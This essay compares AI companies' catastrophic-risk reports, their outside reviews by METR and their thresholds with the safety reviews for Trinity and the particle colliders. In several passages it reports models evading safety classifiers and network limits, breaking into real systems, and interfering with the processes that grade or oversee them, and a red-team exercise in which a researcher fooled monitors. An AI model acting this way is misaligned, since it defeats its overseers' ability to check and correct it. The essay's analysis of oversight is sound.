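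There is a little evidence about the 5 per cent. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes to the report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, had contained a gap for eleven months. The company then raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

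This resembles the record of the collider reviews, in which experts often found flaws but the conclusion survived. Five per cent would therefore be far too low an estimate of the chance of some flaw. It is a guess at the chance of a flaw large enough to overturn the conclusion, and the record does not rule out a figure several times higher or lower.

### Repeated decisions and a growing record

AI companies make a new go-ahead decision for every model, whereas physicists cleared Trinity once and the LHC's reviewers covered its whole programme in one assessment. In 2026, Anthropic published system cards for at least six models between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, and its competitors were releasing models too.

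Small risks add up over many decisions. With the same illustrative numbers, if one argument supports 20 releases in a row and is unsound, each release carries a 2 per cent risk, and the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 33 per cent. Allowing for the 95 per cent chance that the argument is sound, the total risk over the 20 releases is about 1.9 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the first.

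Each safe release is also evidence for the argument. After 20 of them, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. This modest gain depends on the twentieth model being as dangerous as the first. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on another system card, thezvi argued that models improve faster than the methods for aligning them, so the risk keeps rising until something goes wrong, and "no big disaster yet" offsets this only slightly. The LHC had a milder version of this problem, because safe running at one energy did not show that the next was safe.

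AI developers have small failures to study, which the collider physicists lacked because a collider can't make a slightly dangerous black hole. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored, Anthropic found Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain improper access to a service. It concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aims of its own. In several incidents in 2026, models that their testers believed to be isolated from the internet had access to it and broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers some of these incidents.

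Small failures help only if someone notices them. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought the same attack would be very hard for current models because Anthropic can read their written reasoning, and monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost at once. That reassurance depends on models continuing to reason in a form that people can monitor.

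Anthropic was blunter in the documents for its stock-market flotation, filed on 26 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company admitted its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour. The company also said that AI systems, including its own, had tried to interfere with the processes that grade or oversee them, so an evaluation could come out too favourable. It was probably blunter with investors because companies that sell shares can be sued for leaving out a risk, while a laboratory that admits a doubt in a safety review mostly creates problems for itself. Legal liability seems to have produced some candour in public, though Yudkowsky thought only secrecy could.

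### Rivals

Unlike Brookhaven, AI companies have to worry that a less careful competitor will build the same thing first, and this affects how they describe risk. A company can report the total risk from its model, or only the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to the danger from models that others have already released. According to thezvi, Anthropic's current policy is that a risk report should be candid about the total risk even when the company thinks it adds little to that total.

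Marginal risk is open to the same objection as the asteroid test that some officials at CERN and Brookhaven favoured. If each of five companies adds little to the risk from the other four, each can justify going ahead without anyone having to justify the combined risk.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has defended staying in the race. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he argued that a company at the front can raise standards for the whole industry much more effectively than one behind it. He listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. He thought the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months.

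Amodei's critic in that exchange, Nathan Calvin, pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. The argument for staying at the front of AI development is similar to the one for building the bomb before Germany did. It may be right, but it remains a reason to continue however large the reported risk becomes.

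Money was also at stake. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. A public statement about the risks the company was taking had appeared the day before, and by 24 November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it. The Center for AI Safety, to which Hendrycks belongs, organised the statement. Like CERN's 2008 reviewers, the people who write AI companies' safety reports work for the organisation they assess.

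### Outside evaluators

AI models get better outside review in some ways than the colliders got from volunteers such as Kent. Anthropic has repeatedly let METR review its reports, and METR has published disagreements.

METR's access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after its comments. Reviewers working this way can find a gap in the reasoning, as Kent did for RHIC, but they can't find out that a safeguard has been off for eleven months.

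The review of automated research went much further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Evaluators can therefore accept a risk rating while doubting a step in the argument for it, and such doubts help anyone estimating the chance that the argument is wrong.

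Anthropic removed parts of the findings before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that "this makes it harder for others to check METR's work", but wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. This is a serious reason, and the bomb physicists had a similar one for keeping the 1946 report secret for 27 years. In both cases, readers had to trust the few people who saw the evidence. METR at least had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

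Anthropic also had Claude review both the Opus 5 assessment and the August report. This may catch ordinary mistakes, but a misaligned model would have a reason to approve, so Claude's review is least informative about misalignment, the most important question.

Employees sometimes provide an unplanned check. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for its GPT-6 Astra model, and resigned in the autumn of 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him agreeing with other departing staff that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". None of the physicists who wrote the go-ahead assessments for the colliders said anything comparable about the laboratories.

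### A threshold that people read differently

Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone estimated the actual risk. AI companies have come closer to this than the physicists did, because they publish their thresholds in advance. But most of these thresholds describe what a model can do rather than an acceptable level of risk, and the companies can change them. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports, and explained the changes in the August report.

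Even a numerical threshold, such as a doubling of the pace of progress, is hard to apply. In September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI. Six weeks later, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

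Both sides may be reading the rule fairly. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60 per cent of the gain, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold. If AI accounts for nearly all of the gain, the factor is close to 2. The range of 1.3 to 3 is also consistent with either answer. A company that wanted the threshold to restrain it would have to decide in advance who has to prove what when the evidence fits values both above and below the threshold.

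A limit on the probability of catastrophe would be even harder to apply, because nobody can measure that probability, but it would at least limit the thing that matters. Price's limit of one in 10 million is a thousandth of the illustrative figure of 10⁻⁴, so a developer who reported that figure would fail Price's test even if its argument were certainly sound. If a serious flaw in the argument meant a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, a developer could meet the limit only by getting the chance of such a flaw below one in 200,000, which no amount of review could show. A regulator who adopted Price's limit would in practice forbid advanced AI, unless developers could argue that even an unsupervised failure would be harmless.

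### Decisions not to go ahead

The reviews of Trinity, RHIC and the LHC all ended in approval, but AI developers have sometimes decided not to release a model. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

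This is better evidence that a company takes its tests seriously than any number of approvals, because we learn little from a review that always ends in approval. It is still limited evidence. OpenAI had already trained the model, and shelving a public release does not by itself stop staff from using the model. The company also acted on behaviour it had observed, whereas the worst case in Anthropic's argument is misalignment that nobody has observed.

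The ratings for catastrophic risk don't seem to decide these cases either. In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview "very low" while it was holding back models of that class because of what hackers might do with them. It delayed them over a specific danger that engineers could test and then reduce. Plaga similarly proposed that CERN raise the LHC's energy in steps and check the results after each one.

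### Words or numbers

Developers have good reasons to rate catastrophic risk in words. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued about estimates of extinction, a figure such as 10⁻⁴ would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The tests that supply the evidence are also fragile. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's warning that results can change with details such as the order of multiple-choice answers, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic also argues that once it has put the necessary safeguards in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed a threshold.

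*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, recommends examining the actual pathways to a disaster and the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure. A list of eight claims that readers can dispute one by one serves that purpose better than a single probability.

Critics reply that describing risk in words makes it too easy to go ahead. A reader can't compare "low" with a limit, multiply it by the number of people at risk or add it up over 20 releases. The newsletter writer thezvi thinks that the system ultimately depends on trust, since Anthropic can change the contents of its policy at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he later welcomed the August report for revealing alarming things that the company did not have to disclose.

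The history of RHIC supports the critics on the main point. Kent could challenge the reviewers' "comfortable margin of error" because they had published the figures behind it. If they had written only "very low", nobody outside the group could have caught the mistake.

Anthropic could publish a number without claiming precision by stating what range of probabilities it means by "low", for instance between one in 100,000 and one in 100, and what would move a model out of that range. The range would look very wide next to the physicists' figures, but readers could then see whether the change from "very low" in July to "low" in August was a change in wording or a tenfold rise in the risk.
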